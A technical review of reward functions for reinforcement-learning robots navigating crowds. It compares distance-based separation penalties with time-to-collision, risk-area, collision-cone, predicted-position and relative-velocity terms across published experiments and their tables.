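# Reward shaping with safety-distance penalties for reinforcement learning agents in crowds

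## The crowd navigation task and its standard reward

Crowd navigation is the task of moving a robot to a destination through a space where people are walking. Kabir and Mysorewala (2025), in *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots*, trace the field to RHINO and MINERVA, two tour-guide robots that worked in German and American museums in the late 1990s. Older robots followed hand-written avoidance rules. Since about 2016, many researchers have used reinforcement learning instead. A program tries out actions in simulation, receives a number called the reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that bring a higher total reward. The formula that produces the reward is called the reward function.

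The designer uses the reward function to define good behaviour. If it rewards only reaching the goal and penalizes only collisions, the robot scores the same for passing someone at one centimetre as at one metre. Designers therefore add further terms to guide the learning, a practice called reward shaping. A common one in crowd navigation is the separation penalty, a small negative reward at every step in which the robot is too close to someone.

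### The task in reinforcement learning terms

Many experiments use a version of this scene. Five people stand on a circle with a radius of 4 m, and each wants to walk to the opposite side. A robot has to cross too. Everyone heads for the middle at roughly the same time and at about 1 m/s. The robot picks a new velocity every 0.25 s and has 30 s to get across, so one attempt, called an episode, contains at most 120 decisions.

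The state is the information the robot uses to make each decision. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, used this scene to test SARL, a neural network that learns how much weight to give each nearby person. Their state includes the position, velocity and radius of the robot and of every person, plus the robot's goal and preferred speed, but not the people's destinations. An action is a velocity, which SARL chooses from 80 combinations of five speeds and sixteen headings. A policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, and training searches for a good policy.

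A policy's return measures how good it is. The return is the sum of an episode's rewards, with later rewards weighted less by a discount factor γ, which SARL sets at 0.9. For a robot with a preferred speed of 1 m/s, a reward that arrives after t seconds is multiplied by 0.9 to the power t. A goal reward of 1 therefore adds 0.43 to the return if it arrives after 8 s, the time a straight crossing takes, and 0.35 if it arrives after 10 s. This discounting is the standard reward's only incentive to reach the goal quickly. Everett, Chen and How (2018) say explicitly in *Motion Planning Among Dynamic, Decision-Making Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that they rely on the discount for efficiency and give no penalty for each time step.

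The value function gives, for any state, the return the robot can expect from there onwards if it acts well. SARL trains its network to estimate this number. To choose a velocity, the program goes through the available actions, works out where everybody would be one step later, and computes

score = reward for this step + γ^(Δt · v) × value of the next state,

where Δt is the length of the step and v the preferred speed. It then takes the action with the highest score. A separation penalty enters this sum twice. It lowers the score directly when the next step would bring the robot too close, and it lowers the learned value of states from which close passes tend to follow. Everett and colleagues moved to a network that outputs action probabilities directly, as many later systems do, but the rewards still determine the return that training tries to raise.

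### The simulator and its simulated people

The scene comes from vita-epfl's *CrowdNav* (2018), the open simulator and training code that accompanied SARL. By August 2024, GitHub users had made 166 copies of it. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020) keep the crowd size, step length and time limit given above as defaults in a successor code base, *RelationalGraphLearning*. The circle crossing is still a standard training scenario. In *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) train their policy in it and add other layouts only for testing.

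The simulated people move according to optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA). At each step, ORCA rules out velocities that would make a person collide with a neighbour within a short time, then picks the remaining velocity closest to the person's preferred one. It is "reciprocal" because two people on a collision course split the change in velocity needed to avoid each other. For example, if their relative velocity needs to change by 0.4 m/s sideways, each changes their own velocity by 0.2 m/s and relies on the other to do the same.

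That assumption may make a simulated crowd much more cooperative than a real one. ORCA also performs badly when only one party tries to avoid the other. When Chen and colleagues used ORCA to control a robot in a crowd that could not see it, the robot collided in 57% of 500 test cases. Shen and colleagues gave each simulated person a probability of noticing the robot when it was in view. With 20 people, an ORCA robot reached its goal in 97% of episodes when the average probability was 0.7, 78% when it was 0.3, and 69% when it was zero. A policy trained among simulated people who use ORCA and see the robot can come to depend on them to do half the avoiding, whatever its reward function.

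### The reward, term by term

The reward in SARL is older than SARL. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it with a method called CADRL. (The two teams have different first authors: Yu Fan Chen for CADRL, Changan Chen for SARL.) Let d be the clearance, the gap in metres between the robot's edge and the edge of the nearest person, at its smallest during the step. In the SARL version the robot receives:

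- −0.25 if d is below 0, which means contact;
- −0.1 + d/2 if d is between 0 and 0.2 m;
- +1 if the robot has reached its goal;
- 0 in every other case.

Only reaching the goal earns a positive reward, so every good policy must eventually get there. The collision penalty is a quarter the size of the goal reward, but a collision also ends the episode, so the robot loses the goal reward too. For a robot 6 s from the goal, that lost reward has a discounted value of 0.53, about twice the penalty.

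The separation penalty changes linearly with clearance, from zero at 0.2 m, the discomfort distance, to −0.05 at 0.1 m and nearly −0.1 just before contact. At contact, the reward drops abruptly to −0.25. This jump distinguishes a collision from a near miss more clearly than a continuous penalty would.

The middle term has appeared in several forms. The CADRL paper prints it as −0.1 − d/2, which would penalize a gap of 0.19 m more than one of 0.01 m. This is probably a misprint, since SARL claims to follow the same formula but has a plus sign. Everett and colleagues print −0.1 + 0.05d, which varies so little with d that the penalty is still 0.09 at the outer edge of the zone. The definition of d also changed. In CADRL, d is the smallest gap expected over the next second if the other agent keeps its velocity, whereas in SARL it is the smallest gap during the step just taken.

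There is a larger discrepancy in the code, where the penalty in *RelationalGraphLearning* is (d − 0.2) × 0.5 × the step length. The first two factors match SARL's printed formula exactly, but the third, 0.25, reduces the penalty to a quarter. This can change which path has the higher return. Suppose a robot squeezes through the crowd, spends four steps at a clearance of 0.1 m from the fourth second on, and arrives after 10 s. Its return is about 0.35 − 0.13 = 0.22 under the printed formula and about 0.32 under the coded one. A detour that arrives after 12 s with nobody nearby returns 0.28 under both, so it has the higher return only under the printed formula. Anyone comparing separation penalties across papers needs to know which version produced the results.

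### Why designers charge before contact

Without the middle term, the robot would learn about other people only from collisions. A collision yields a single number at the end of an episode, some time after the decision that caused it, so it takes many episodes to learn which earlier action was the mistake. Collisions also become rare as the policy improves, leaving little information to learn from while the policy still needs improvement. A separation penalty provides a signal for near misses, which are more frequent, at the step when the robot is too close.

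Everett and colleagues report that an untrained agent wanders at random and almost never earns a positive reward, which gives it little to learn from. They therefore first trained the network to imitate an existing CADRL policy. After that phase, the agents reached their goals reliably when alone but still avoided collisions poorly. SARL also starts with imitation, using 3,000 ORCA episodes. So the robot can already cross a room when training with the separation penalty begins.

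The term also reflects people's dislike of close passes, even when nobody gets hurt. Chen and colleagues describe SARL's middle term as a penalty on uncomfortable distances. This purpose conflicts with the term's role as a training aid, because a comfort penalty is meant to change the best policy, which a pure training aid should leave unchanged.

CADRL's results suggest that the penalty changed the agents' behaviour. During training, the gap between two passing agents shrank from 0.4 m to 0.2 m, the distance at which the penalty begins. In random tests with two agents, the average minimum separation was 0.199 m, compared with 0.122 m for ORCA. Chen and colleagues did not train a CADRL policy without the penalty, so the comparison with ORCA also reflects the other differences between the methods. Still, the average minimum separation was within a millimetre of the threshold, which is fairly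 persuasive evidence that the penalty had an effect.

*Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Everett and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment that varied the size of penalty regions. It added a second term to the CADRL reward, which penalised an agent when another was in a position that broke a convention such as passing on the right. Training converged within 700 episodes with the original regions, took 1,250 with regions 30% smaller, and could become unstable or diverge with larger ones. As long as training converged, the size of the regions made little difference to the final policy, because the desired behaviour lay outside them. In a dense crowd, by contrast, a robot may be unable to reach its goal without entering somebody's discomfort zone.

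The 0.2 m zone also gives very little warning. A robot and a person heading straight at each other, each moving at 1 m/s, close 0.5 m in a single 0.25 s step, so they can collide without first incurring the separation penalty. The penalty mostly applies to slow approaches and glancing passes, and the robot has to rely on its value function to anticipate other collisions.

### SARL's original tests

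Chen and colleagues tested each method on 500 random circle crossings in two settings. People reacted to one another in both, but they avoided the robot only in the visible setting and ignored it in the invisible one. The measures included discomfort frequency, the share of the episode in which clearance was below 0.2 m. LSTM-RL in the table is their adaptation of Everett and colleagues' method, and LM-SARL is SARL with a small map of each person's neighbours.

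| Method | Invisible: success | Invisible: collision | Invisible: time (s) | Visible: success | Visible: collision | Visible: time (s) | Visible: discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 0.43 | 0.57 | 10.86 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 12.29 | 0.00 |
| CADRL | 0.78 | 0.22 | 10.80 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 10.82 | 0.10 |
| LSTM-RL | 0.95 | 0.03 | 11.82 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 11.29 | 0.05 |
| SARL | 1.00 | 0.00 | 10.55 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 10.58 | 0.02 |
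| LM-SARL | 1.00 | 0.00 | 10.46 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 10.59 | 0.03 |

These results made SARL a baseline, but it did not repeat its near-perfect success in later tests with denser crowds. A discomfort frequency of 0.02 is about 0.2 s per crossing, or roughly one step, and CADRL's 0.10 is a little over a second. ORCA's zeros in the visible setting are by design, because the team gave its agent an extra 0.1 m of virtual radius.

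The table is weak evidence about the separation penalty. Chen and colleagues switched the penalty off in the invisible setting to leave fewer influences on collision avoidance, so the policies with perfect scores there were not penalized for close passes. In the visible setting the penalty was on, but people also made room for the robot. CADRL's collision rate falls from 22% in the invisible setting to 3% in the visible one, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of people making room. Within each setting every learned policy had the same reward, so the table compares networks.

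The team also reported average return, which mainly reflects arrival time. In the invisible setting, SARL never collided and could not incur the separation penalty. Its return was 0.338, close to the 0.33 that the goal reward is worth when discounted over SARL's arrival time of 10.55 s. In the visible setting, ORCA never entered anyone's discomfort zone but scored only 0.284, chiefly because it took 12.29 s to reach the goal.

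### The same structure in 2026

Recent reward functions keep the same structure but use different values. Shen and colleagues give +10 for reaching the goal and −20 for a collision. When the clearance d is below 0.25 m, they add 10(d − 0.25), a penalty that reaches −2.5 just before contact. In *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations*, Bao, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained iCrowdNav, a robot that steers by camera and reads people's body poses. They give +20 for reaching the goal and −20 for a collision, and add 0.5(d − 0.9) when d is below 0.9 m.

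| Reward function | Goal | Collision | Separation penalty | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARL, Chen and colleagues | +1 | −0.25 | −0.1 + d/2 below 0.2 m | none |
| H2INT, Shen and colleagues | +10 | −20 | 10(d − 0.25) below 0.25 m | +4 per metre of progress; −0.025 per step |
| iCrowdNav, Bao and colleagues | +20 | −20 | 0.5(d − 0.9) below 0.9 m | +3.2 per metre of progress; charge for fast turning |

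Relative to the goal reward, the collision penalty is eight times as large in H2INT as in SARL, and four times as large in iCrowdNav. H2INT's separation penalty at the point of contact is two and a half times SARL's printed one, on the same relative scale. iCrowdNav's separation penalty is always below 0.45 against a goal reward of 20, which is less than a quarter of SARL's proportion, but it starts at a much greater distance.

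Distance is also defined differently in iCrowdNav. Bao and colleagues count a collision when d falls to the robot's radius, so d is not clearance, and 0.9 m is not directly comparable with 0.25 m. Their d also applies to walls and furniture, so in a passage 2.5 m wide, the width of their warehouse test, the robot avoids the penalty only in the middle 0.7 m.

The main addition is the progress term, which rewards the robot for each metre it moves closer to its goal and penalizes it for each metre it moves away. This gives these robots a signal on almost every step, whereas SARL's robot gets zero on most steps. On a typical 6 m task in iCrowdNav, progress can add about 19 points before discounting, nearly as much as reaching the goal. However, both teams define the reward as a list of mutually exclusive cases, and the progress term applies only when the robot is outside the discomfort zone.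 Inside the zone, the robot receives the separation penalty and no reward for moving forward. A close pass therefore lowers the robot's reward by more than the separation penalty alone, and this loss does not fade to zero at the edge of the zone.

Bao and colleagues defend their simple reward formula by arguing that the robot's visual representation already captures people's intentions, so carefully tuned reward terms are unnecessary. They show that performance suffers when parts of that representation are removed. However, they do not try another reward function, so the claim about tuning remains untested.

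### How researchers score the result

Three rates describe how episodes end. The success rate, also called the safe success rate, is the share of episodes in which the robot reaches its goal without a collision. The collision rate is the share that end in a collision, and the timeout rate is the share in which time runs out first. The three rates should add up to 100%. A high timeout rate can be a sign of freezing, in which the robot stops because every way forward seems too risky. Definitions vary. Bao and colleagues define success as the share of trials without a collision, which, read literally, would include trials in which the robot never reached its goal.

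Navigation time and path length measure efficiency, but papers often average them over successful episodes only, which makes a policy that fails in the hard cases look more efficient than it is. In Shen and colleagues' test with 20 unresponsive people, ORCA averaged 13.8 s over the 69% of episodes it completed, while H2INT averaged 14.5 s over 95%. The CADRL paper measures extra time to goal, which is the time taken minus the time a straight run at preferred speed would take, so that routes of different lengths can be compared.

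Minimum distance is the smallest clearance in an episode, but it doesn't show how long the robot stayed that close. Time in personal space is the number of seconds, or the share of the episode, that the robot spends within a set distance of someone. SARL's discomfort frequency is one version, with a limit of 0.2 m of clearance. Bao and colleagues report seconds within 0.8 m, in successful trials only. Such figures can't be compared across papers unless the distances match, and Kabir and Mysorewala list the lack of standard social metrics among the field's main setbacks.

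Time to collision accounts for motion as well as distance. It is the number of seconds until contact if everyone keeps their present velocity. If p is the person's position relative to the robot, v is the person's relative velocity and R is the sum of the two radii, time to collision is the smallest positive t for which the length of p + vt equals R. If no such t exists, the two are not on a collision course. For example, if a robot and a person each have a radius of 0.3 m and their centres are 2 m apart, the clearance between them is 1.4 m. At that clearance, contact is 0.7 s away if they approach head-on at 1 m/s each, but 7 s away if the robot is catching up from behind at a relative speed of 0.2 m/s.

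## Choosing what to measure: distance, motion or predicted collision

Suppose one person is 0.3 m from the robot and walking away, while another is 1.5 m away and coming straight at it, with the gap closing at 1.5 m/s. The first person is not on a collision course, so the time to collision is undefined. For the second it is 1.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1 s, which leaves the robot four decisions at a step length of 0.25 s. The second person is the greater danger, but a penalty that depends only on clearance, and grows as clearance shrinks, will be at least as large for the first person, whatever its curve or weight.

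With SARL's discomfort distance of 0.2 m, the robot receives no penalty for either person. A wider zone gives earlier warning, but it also penalizes the robot for people who are moving away. At 0.5 m, the robot receives a penalty for the departing person but still none for the approaching one.

Xie and Dames (2023), in *DRL-VO*, call distance penalties zero-order functions because they depend on position but not velocity. They argue that relative motion matters more, since people in dense crowds often follow each other closely but leave more room when walking in opposite directions. Clearance is still the usual choice. For example, *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) uses the weaker version of SARL's penalty, the one in its code, which is at most 0.025 per step, compared with a goal reward of 1.

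### Time to collision

The most direct remedy is to penalise a short time to collision. Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *TASC*, do this for a service robot that steers like a wheelchair and cannot sidestep. They use a simple estimate:

time to collision ≈ (distance between centres − sum of radii) ÷ closing speed

The closing speed is the rate at which the gap is shrinking at that moment. If the gap is not shrinking, the program records no threat. When the predicted time to collision, t, is below 2.5 s, the robot receives a penalty of 3 × (0.5 − t/5), where t is in seconds and 3 is the weight. Under this term, the robot therefore receives no penalty for the departing person and a penalty of 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 for the approaching one.

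The estimate is exact for a head-on approach. For people on crossing paths it is too short, because the gap closes more and more slowly as they draw level. For example, a person's centre may be 2 m ahead, with the person approaching at 1 m/s and drifting sideways at 1 m/s. If the robot's and person's radii add up to 0.65 m, the estimate is 1.35 s, but the two will pass with a 0.76 m gap between them. The exact calculation at the end of the previous section would show no collision course. The simple estimate therefore penalises the robot for some harmless crossings, which may be useful if people are likely to change direction.

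TASC also keeps a clearance penalty, with a weight of 7, that starts at 1.35 m. In the opening example, this term gives a penalty of 4.2 for the departing person and none for the approaching one. The program scales all these figures by the same step length. Even with time to collision in the reward, the total penalty for the departing person is more than four times that for the approaching one. Adding a motion term to a distance term corrects this order only if the motion term has enough weight relative to the distance term.

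Using time to collision helped. Malmir and colleagues trained four policies with it and four without, each from a different random seed. Mean success rose from 88.2% to 92.4% with 5 people, from 83.3% to 88.1% with 7, and from 72.0% to 78.6% with 10. In the largest crowd, collisions with people fell from 24.2% to 18.4%. At every crowd size, the worst policy with time to collision beat the best policy without it. This is stronger evidence than most of the comparisons below provide, since those report one trained policy per reward.

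However, time to collision was also one of the robot's inputs, and the team removed both the input and the reward term when retraining. In a separate test, they kept a trained policy unchanged but set this input to "no threat" for every person. The success rate with ten people dropped from 78.8% to 41.7%. The policy relied on the input, so the retraining result cannot show how much the reward term contributed.

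### Zones that grow with speed

Another approach keeps the discomfort zone but varies its size. In the simplest version, the discomfort distance is a fixed length plus a constant times the person's speed. Samsani and Muhammad's Danger-Zones (2021) similarly cover where a person could soon be, given their current velocity. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and socially compliant robot navigation in crowds with fast-moving pedestrians*, object that the person's own speed is not enough. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s has the same zone whether the robot is following at 1 m/s or approaching head-on at 1 m/s, although the gap grows at 0.4 m/s in the first case and closes at 2.4 m/s in the second.

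Their alternative, Risk-Area, starts from the physics of impact. If a robot of mass m₁ hits a person of mass m₂ at closing speed u, the impulse is

(1 + e) × m₁m₂u ÷ (m₁ + m₂),

where e, between 0 and 1, describes how much the bodies bounce. Doubling the closing speed doubles the impulse, so closing speed measures how bad a collision would be as well as how soon it might happen. The penalty at each step has two parts:

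- 0.1 × (1 − d/0.2) if the clearance d is below 0.2 m, and 0.1 on contact;
- 0.1 × u ÷ (sum of the two maximum speeds) if u is positive and d is below 0.2 + 0.35u.

The first part is SARL's separation penalty. The second is a time-to-collision rule in another form, because d < 0.2 + 0.35u means that the gap will shrink to 0.2 m in less than 0.35 s. If the robot is outside every Risk-Area at each decision, decisions are less than 0.35 s apart, and the robot and the people around it keep constant velocities between decisions, the robot cannot collide with anyone. In the opening example, the penalty starts when the approaching person is 0.73 m away, about half a second before contact.

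The two parts also push the robot in different directions. Clearance rises fastest if the robot moves directly away from the person, which may be away from its goal. Closing speed falls fastest if the robot moves sideways, so that the person is no longer heading straight at it. Feng and colleagues show that these directions are always at right angles, and argue that the robot therefore learns from the speed term to go round people instead of backing off.

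The rewards were compared on three networks, in crowds where people could walk at up to 3 m/s and did not react to the robot. The table gives success and discomfort frequency in circle crossings for a robot that can move in any direction.

| Network | Success: distance | Success: Danger-Zones | Success: Risk-Area | Discomfort: distance | Discomfort: Danger-Zones | Discomfort: Risk-Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
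| CADRL | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| LSTM-RL | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| SARL | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Risk-Area also had the highest success rate in the other two layouts and for a robot with restricted steering. This consistency is encouraging, but Risk-Area adds a second penalty to the distance penalty, which changes what is measured and also roughly doubles the maximum penalty for a near miss. A distance penalty of twice the size would have been a useful control.

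### Collision cones

Time to collision depends on both direction and distance, while a collision cone uses direction alone. The cone is bounded by the lines from the robot's centre that just touch a circle around the person, with a radius equal to the sum of the robot's and the person's radii. If the robot's velocity relative to the person points between these lines, the two will collide unless one of them changes course. The sine of the cone's half-angle is the sum of the radii divided by the distance between centres. With radii of 0.3 m each, the half-angle is 17° when the centres are 2.1 m apart and 42° when they are 0.9 m apart.

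Anas, Ong and Malik (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Mapless Crowd Navigation with Perceived Risk*, combine the cone with distance in a number they call collision probability, which is the average of a time score and a distance score. If the relative velocity lies in the cone, the time score is 0.15 s divided by the time to collision, with a maximum of 1. Otherwise it is zero. The distance score rises from 0 at 0.6 m, the range of their laser scanner, to 1 at 0.105 m. The result is a hand-made index of danger, since nobody fitted it to how often collisions happen. It also wrongly rates the departing person in the opening example as more dangerous (0.30) than the approaching one (0.075), because half the index depends on distance and the time score is low until just before contact.

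This risk index is part of the robot's observations, not its reward, which has no separation penalty. The program calculates the index for everyone in view and gives the robot the position and velocity of the most dangerous. Anas and colleagues argue that a robot gets no reward signal once it is deployed, so a policy trained with risk only in its reward has to infer risk from raw sensor data. Their robot succeeded in every run among 20 moving obstacles in each of four layouts. With only ten runs per layout, a robot that failed a quarter of the time would still have a 6% chance of succeeding in all ten runs of a given layout. Versions without the index also reached their goals but took longer, often because they made wide detours. The experiment therefore shows that the index improves efficiency, but it does not test risk as a penalty.

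A designer can also reward the robot for heading in a safe direction. In an early version, Patel, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *DWA-RL*, rewarded it for passing on the side an obstacle was moving away from, and penalised it on the other side. Xie and Dames considered this too conservative, since it slowed the robot and could cause deadlock in dense crowds. Their own term, for a robot with a top speed of 0.5 m/s, uses collision cones to search for a better heading:

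1. The program samples many possible headings at the robot's current speed.
2. For each heading, it subtracts each person's velocity from the robot's and rejects the heading if the result points into that person's cone.
3. Of the headings left, it keeps the one closest to the direction of a sub-goal 2 m ahead on the planned route.
4. The robot receives 0.6 × (π/6 − |θ|), where θ is the angle in radians between its present heading and the chosen one.

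A robot facing the right way earns 0.31 per step. The reward falls to zero when the robot is 30° off and is negative beyond that. If every sampled heading leads into a cone, the program sets θ to 90° and the robot loses 0.63. This may happen often in a dense crowd because the cone has no time limit, so a person ten seconds from contact blocks a heading as completely as a person one second away. Xie and Dames list difficulty finding a free direction at very high densities as one cause of failure.

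Two policies were trained among 34 people in a simulated university lobby, one with the heading term and one without. Both also had a distance penalty that began at 1.2 m. The heading term raised the share of collision-free trials from 0.84 to 0.94 with 5 people, from 0.75 to 0.88 with 35, and from 0.60 to 0.79 with 55. Average speed hardly changed, so the improvement did not come from the robot slowing down.

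Some of this gain may have come from following the route better rather than from avoiding people. When nobody is nearby, the best heading is the direction of the sub-goal, so the term also rewards the robot for following its route. With only 5 people in the lobby, the term shortened the average path from 6.1 m to 5.3 m. With 25 people, success rose from 0.53 to 0.84 in one unfamiliar building, but only from 0.83 to 0.86 in an open square. A control that rewarded the robot for facing the sub-goal, regardless of the people around it, would have separated the two effects.

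### Predicted positions

All the measures so far assume that people keep their present velocity. A trajectory predictor can allow for turns. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph*, predict each person's position for the next five steps and penalise the robot for being in any of those places. If the robot overlaps the position predicted for k steps ahead, the penalty is

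−20 ÷ 2^k,

where −20 is the collision penalty. The possible values are −10, −5, −2.5, −1.25 and −0.625. If several predictions overlap the robot, only the largest penalty counts, and the same applies across people. These are large amounts beside a goal reward of 10 and a progress reward of 2 per metre. One step in a place that a person will reach at the next step costs as much as the goal is worth.

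The formula compares people's future positions with the robot's present one. It therefore penalises a robot for standing in someone's path, even if it will be gone before the person arrives. When the robot drives towards someone standing still, the formula applies no penalty before contact, because that person's predicted positions are all the same. *RANGER* (2026) avoids this by comparing the robot and each person at the same future moments. It finds the smallest distance between their paths over the next 24 steps of 0.16 s, or nearly 4 s. For its collision-avoidance skill, it adds a preference for a safe velocity, chosen from 244 candidates much as in Xie and Dames' search.

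Liu and colleagues tested how much prediction quality matters. Up to 20 people moved around a 12 m square, ignored the robot and sometimes changed their goals. They measured intrusion, the share of steps in which the robot was somewhere a person would actually be within the next five steps.

| Predictor | Success | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 16.1% |
| Constant velocity | 87% | 7.0% |
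| Learned network | 89% | 4.2% |
| True future positions | 90% | 1.7% |

Assuming constant velocity gave 20 points of the 23-point improvement in success, and better prediction mainly reduced intrusion. Liu and colleagues point out that their simulated people follow ORCA and tend to walk in straight lines when nobody is near, so a learned predictor may help more among real people. The policy in the first row is also a weak baseline because it had neither predictions as input nor a penalty for closeness, so the table does not show that predicted positions are a better measure than clearance.

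The simulated people never reacted to the robot, but real people step aside. The review *Social robot navigation* criticises several prediction-based methods for forecasting people's motion without modelling the robot's influence on it. A robot trained on such forecasts may avoid paths that people would have cleared for it.

*SafeCrowdNav* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same halving penalty and adds a safety score with three parts. The first is a collision probability, built from bell-shaped curves that peak close to a person and in the direction that person is heading. Its weight must be negative for the score to fall as danger rises. The second rewards the robot for keeping its direction, measured by the cosine of the angle between successive velocities. The third is a penalty of d − 0.2 for each person whose clearance d is below 0.2 m. The score therefore mixes risk, smoothness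 and comfort, so a robot can offset some risk by driving straight.

In 10,000 test episodes, the full system succeeded in 98.6% and collided in 1.4%. Without the safety score, but with the team's other changes to exploration and memory, it succeeded in 98.0% and collided in 1.9%. The earlier method the team built on succeeded in 96.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the other changes, and no test shows which part of the safety score produced the rest.

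### The relative-velocity reward

Maddumage, Kodagoda and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Velocity-Based Reward Model for Socially-Aware Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran one of the few experiments to change this part of the reward across several methods. Their penalty is a smooth hill around each person, stretched in the direction in which the person is moving relative to the robot. Let v be the relative speed, x the robot's position along that direction, measured from the person, and y its position across it. The penalty is

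R = A · exp(−c · [x² ÷ (v + 1)^1.8 + y² · (v + 1)^0.2]) if x is zero or more,

R = A · exp(−c · (v + 1)^0.2 · [x² + y²]) if x is negative.

When x is positive, the person is coming towards the robot's side. Higher speed then makes the penalty fade more slowly with distance along the line of approach. In every other direction it fades slightly faster.

At zero relative speed, R must equal the collision penalty of −0.25 at contact and −0.01 at the discomfort distance of 0.2 m. For radii of 0.3 m each, these conditions give c = 11.5 and A = −15.7. The program then limits R to a minimum of −0.25 and adds 0.01, so the penalty runs from −0.24 to zero at the edge of the discomfort zone. If several people trigger penalties, the robot receives only the largest one.

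The exponent 1.8 comes from a stopping distance. Two people walking towards each other at 1.5 m/s each, with a reaction time of half a second, need about 2.5 m between them to stop safely. With radii of 0.5 m and a relative speed of 3 m/s, the formula reaches its full value at nearly the same clearance, 4^0.9 − 1 = 2.48 m.

In the opening example, with radii of 0.3 m, the robot receives no penalty for the departing person. It receives none for the approaching person at 1.5 m either, but the penalty begins at 1.22 m and reaches its maximum at 0.77 m, half a second before contact. From there on the penalty is 0.24 at every step, almost as much as for a collision. SARL's distance penalty never exceeds 0.1, so the new reward differs from SARL's in the size of its penalty as well as in what it measures.

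Maddumage and colleagues trained CADRL, LSTM-RL, SARL and SOADRL networks with each reward. SOADRL has an extra input channel for static obstacles. Training used 5 people, who followed ORCA but did not always notice the robot. They then tested each policy on 500 cases at each of four crowd sizes, with a time limit of 25 s. The table gives success rates.

| Network | Reward | 5 people | 10 people | 15 people | 20 people |
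|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADRL | distance | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| CADRL | relative velocity | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| LSTM-RL | distance | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| LSTM-RL | relative velocity | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| SARL | distance | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| SARL | relative velocity | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| SOADRL | distance | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| SOADRL | relative velocity | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
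| SOADRL, fine-tuned | distance | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| SOADRL, fine-tuned | relative velocity | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.37 |

With 5 people, the number used in training, the choice of reward makes little difference for the first three networks, but it matters more in larger crowds. With 20 people, SARL's success rate rose from 0.44 to 0.59, far more than chance variation among 500 test cases would explain, while SOADRL's fell from 0.34 to 0.25. Maddumage and colleagues suspected that the cause of SOADRL's decline was its obstacle channel, which had no obstacles to train on in an open room, so they trained the network further with six static obstacles. The relative-velocity reward was then ahead with 5 and 10 people, about level with 15 and slightly behind with 20. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't confirm it, since the extra training could have helped for other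 reasons.

They also recorded the shortest time to collision in each episode. With 20 people, its average rose from 3.29 s to 3.80 s for SARL and from 3.64 s to 4.32 s for SOADRL, but fell from 2.84 s to 2.74 s for LSTM-RL. SOADRL thus kept people further from collision but reached its goal less often. The larger penalty may have made it hesitate until time ran out, but the paper does not give the separate collision and timeout rates needed to confirm this.

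The results are reasonable evidence that relative velocity helps a policy cope with crowds larger than those it trained in. However, they do not separate the effect of velocity from that of the penalty's size, and they do not include the variation between training runs. A 2026 retest of this reward is discussed later, with rewards for changes in risk.

*SINRL* (2025) uses relative velocity to measure social fit more than collision risk. It adopts an existing reward that penalizes the robot for each person within a set radius, in proportion to the difference between the robot's velocity and that person's. The reward adds a fixed penalty if the robot is in that person's personal space. This encourages the robot to move with the people around it.

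### What each measure needs from sensors and prediction

Measures that warn earlier require more information. The table shows five of the measures for a person walking at 1.5 m/s straight toward a stationary robot. The person and robot each have a radius of 0.3 m, and the time step is 0.25 s.

| Measure | Clearance at first penalty | Time before contact | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance, as in SARL | 0.20 m | 0.13 s | positions and radii |
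| Risk-Area, Feng and colleagues | 0.73 m | 0.48 s | the same, plus velocities |
| Relative-velocity reward, Maddumage and colleagues | 1.22 m | 0.82 s | the same, plus velocities |
| Predicted positions, Liu and colleagues | 1.88 m | 1.25 s | recent positions and a predictor |
| Time to collision, Malmir and colleagues | 3.75 m | 2.50 s | positions, radii and velocities |

Velocity is harder to measure than position. If a sensor locates people with a typical error of 0.1 m, and the program estimates velocity from two readings 0.25 s apart, the typical velocity error is √2 × 0.1 ÷ 0.25 = 0.57 m/s. For the approaching person in the opening example, the estimated time to collision could easily be anything from 0.7 s to 1.6 s. The error can also change the sign of the closing speed, so a person 0.3 m away who is leaving at 0.3 m/s may appear to be approaching at 0.27 m/s, about 1.1 s from contact.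 Averaging over more readings reduces this noise but makes the estimate slower to respond when somebody turns.

Errors also grow the further ahead the program looks. A velocity error of 0.3 m/s shifts the predicted position by 0.04 m after 0.13 s, but by 0.75 m after 2.5 s. The larger shift is more than the combined radii of the robot and the person, so it can turn a predicted collision into a miss.

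In simulation, the program can compute the reward from exact positions and velocities, so measurement errors do not affect it, but they still cause difficulty at deployment. Malmir and colleagues added an error of 0.1 m to the positions the robot observed, both in training and in testing, but computed velocities and time to collision from the exact state. Their policy learned to depend on values that no real sensor will supply as accurately. Their test on the physical robot used virtual pedestrians, so it did not show how much sensor errors would reduce performance.

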